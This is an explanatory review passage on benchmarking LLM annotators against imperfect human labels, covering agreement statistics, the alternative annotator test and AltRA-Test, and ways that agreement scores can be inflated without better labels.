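Most benchmarks for labelers use human labels as the reference, so their scores depend on how good those labels are. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 annotations about how scientific papers had collected their data. All had passed human quality control, but 26% were wrong. Many of the wrong annotations listed human-written labels as model-generated.

Experts also disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three researchers with expertise in communication each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. They mostly agreed, but the study calls their remaining disagreements reasonable and concludes that expert ratings are not a ground truth for computing a model's accuracy.

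Unreliable reference labels can make a model look better than it is. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, which had very low reliability even among experts. By the usual metrics, one family of models reached "super-human" results on every task. As in Richie and colleagues' simulation, a model can beat the agreement between people simply because people are inconsistent. Methods that account for unreliable labels showed that the same models relied on spurious correlations, and that both models and people had racial biases. The analysis also found tasks on which the models could cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias.

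Some items have no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, criticise the common practice of collecting several ratings per item, reducing them to one gold label and measuring how often an LLM matches it. Items can be ambiguous and raters can disagree on principle, and a single label discards information about both.

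Suppose five people rate each of 100 messages as rude or polite. They all agree on 50 messages and split 3 to 2 on the other 50. Two LLMs each match the majority on 80 messages:

- LLM A is right about all 50 clear messages and sides with the minority on 20 of the split ones.
- LLM B is wrong about 20 clear messages and sides with the majority on every split one.

Labelers A and B both score 80% against the majority label. When they are scored by how often they match a randomly chosen rater, A gets 76% and B gets 60%, because B contradicts every rater on a fifth of the messages. The method of combining ratings can therefore determine which labeler looks better.

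Hidden test items can measure human accuracy without a trusted expert. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an audit of specialists with doctoral-level training who checked factual claims in long research reports. A quarter of the claims were test items with known answers. The researchers made many of these by altering a supported claim, so they only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error. But these errors, like those in AQuA, are planted, and may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

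### Do LLMs match people?

If people are an imperfect reference, a benchmark could test whether an LLM agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, 13 LLMs labelled 100 texts with the same instructions as three human coders. The coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, all doctoral students in political science or public policy. Another 165 people recruited online each labelled 20 texts from one study.

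The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders with the average alpha between LLMs and coders. The ranges leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

| Studies | Between coders | Between LLMs and coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

LLMs and coders also tended to disagree on the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, an LLM matched a coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, but 66% when they did not. LLMs disagreed with one another far more on texts where the coders disagreed. The online workers disagreed more on those texts too, but they matched the coders less often than the LLMs did.

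Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, and that when an LLM and a person disagree, the LLM is not necessarily wrong. They see little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. For one study, they wrote clearer definitions and rules, which raised the coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. With the same instructions, several recent LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the smaller models got worse.

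People and LLMs finding the same texts hard does not show that any of them are right. Suppose 80 of 100 texts are easy and everyone labels them the same way. On the other 20, each person and each LLM independently has a 70% chance of giving the correct label. Any two labelers, whether people or LLMs, agree on 58% of the hard texts (0.7² + 0.3²), and all disagreement falls on those 20 texts. The majority of three labelers is right about 78% of the hard texts.

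If the chance of a correct label is instead 30%, because the wording misleads most readers, two labelers still agree on 58% of the hard texts and the disagreements are still confined to those texts, but the majority of three is right only 22% of the time. The agreement statistics are identical in the two cases. Agreement on the 80 easy texts doesn't show that their labels are correct either, since all the labelers could be making the same mistake on some of them.

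Nakamura and colleagues describe agreement with people as one piece of evidence that the labels are valid, but do not claim that the labels are true. They compared their three coders' labels with those of the original annotators in three studies and of specialists in two. They found no systematic sign that the annotators or specialists disagreed with the coders more than the coders disagreed with each other. This makes it less likely that the coders made a mistake peculiar to them, but it cannot rule out a mistake that most readers share.

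The standard the LLMs matched was also fairly low. The coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, and the researchers say a trained team would probably agree more often. The coders' alpha for identifying emotive rhetoric was −0.02, so matching them on that task means little.

The same study shows why agreement scores are hard to compare across tasks. The same three people, using instructions built from one template, reached an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning and −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. Two other tasks had almost equal raw agreement, 88% and 90%, but alphas of 0.73 and 0.37, partly because positive texts were rare in the second. Ranking data sets by alpha would therefore mostly reflect differences between the tasks rather than differences in label quality.

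The finding may not extend to every subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs label features of rituals in 567 descriptions by anthropologists. Average F1 scores against an expert's labels for 115 features ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

Two people also labelled six other features, all kinds of synchronised behaviour. Their kappa averaged 0.57, compared with 0.23 for pairs of LLMs. People tended to overlook behaviour that was present, with a miss rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 4%, while most LLMs reported behaviour that was absent. For synchronised singing, on which people almost always agreed (kappa 0.92), the best LLM had an F1 of 0.75. Two very small models lowered the LLM averages, but even the strongest models fell short on features that people found easy.

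### The alternative annotator test

A team deciding whether to replace people with an LLM needs a yes-or-no answer, not just two similar agreement scores. Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025):

1. Set one human annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how well the LLM and that annotator each match the remaining annotators.
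3. Test whether the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, allowing it a small handicap because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The procedure requires the same people to label every test item. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 data sets they collected did not meet this condition, and developed a version that does not require it. Their method draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. By default, the test allows the replacement to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may drop by 0.04, to 0.56. The LLM passes if the drop is significantly smaller than this at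 the 5% level.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when a model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since each extra prompt is another chance to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model, including those with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, passed on the CEBaB data set, but none passed on four others. On a task about loneliness, people's labels had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one label lowered it to 0.61 at best.

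In cases where the true labels are known, LLMs that pass the test tend to be accurate. In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The researchers also checked the test on photographs with existing gold labels, where people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

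Recognising objects in photographs is a favourable case because most human mistakes there are occasional slips. Omar and colleagues note that errors shared by people and LLMs limit every test that relies on human labels. But when they simulated such a bias, their test still rejected most of the less accurate models.

The test is also of little use when people barely agree. An LLM that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, because the permitted drop grows with disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They suggest ranking LLMs by the alpha of the mixed panels, but only within one data set, so their score can't be used to compare quality across tasks either.

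### Raising agreement without improving the labels

Any agreement target gives labelers a reason to agree, which is often easier than labeling correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are hateful, of which 40 contain slurs and 60 express hatred indirectly. Two annotators each find all 40 messages with slurs and a random half of the indirect ones. Each has a sensitivity of 70% and an accuracy of 97%, and their kappa is 0.77, just below the usual threshold of 0.8.

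The project then changes the instructions so that only messages with slurs count as hateful. Both annotators now mark the same 40 messages, and their kappa rises to 1. If the aim is still to find all hateful messages, their sensitivity has fallen to 40% and their accuracy to 94%. Kappa rose because the annotators no longer had to decide whether messages without slurs were hateful, which was the hard part of the task.

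Nakamura and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Counting keywords is perfectly repeatable but rarely captures the concept that researchers care about, and coding every unclear text as negative can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after they clarified their instructions, which could mean that the coders understood the concept better or that the new rules defined a narrower one. We can't tell which from agreement alone, but comparing the labels with those of specialists who had not seen the new rules would help.

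A team can also take shortcuts that leave the labels unchanged, such as dropping the disputed items before computing the score, adding easy items, or reporting AC1 instead of kappa when one class is rare. With LLM annotators, it can use models that make the same mistakes, or choose a prompt that sends unclear cases to a default label, as in MultiSoc-4D. Each of these can raise a data set's score without making it better for training. Even a real increase in agreement does not guarantee a better model, as Wilm and colleagues found with their pathologists.

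Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting unresolved cases separately instead of assigning them to a class. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 180 of the other 900 are positive, the share of positive texts lies between 18% and 28%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are counted as positive. To avoid reading every text, researchers can use disagreement between LLMs to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have checked, much as in prediction-powered inference.

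A team that reports such a range has less reason to hide disagreement, because treating unclear texts as clear no longer improves its main score. But the basic version of the method assumes that labels on unambiguous texts are correct. If every LLM and person misreads a text in the same way, the text counts as unambiguous, and the true share can lie outside the range.
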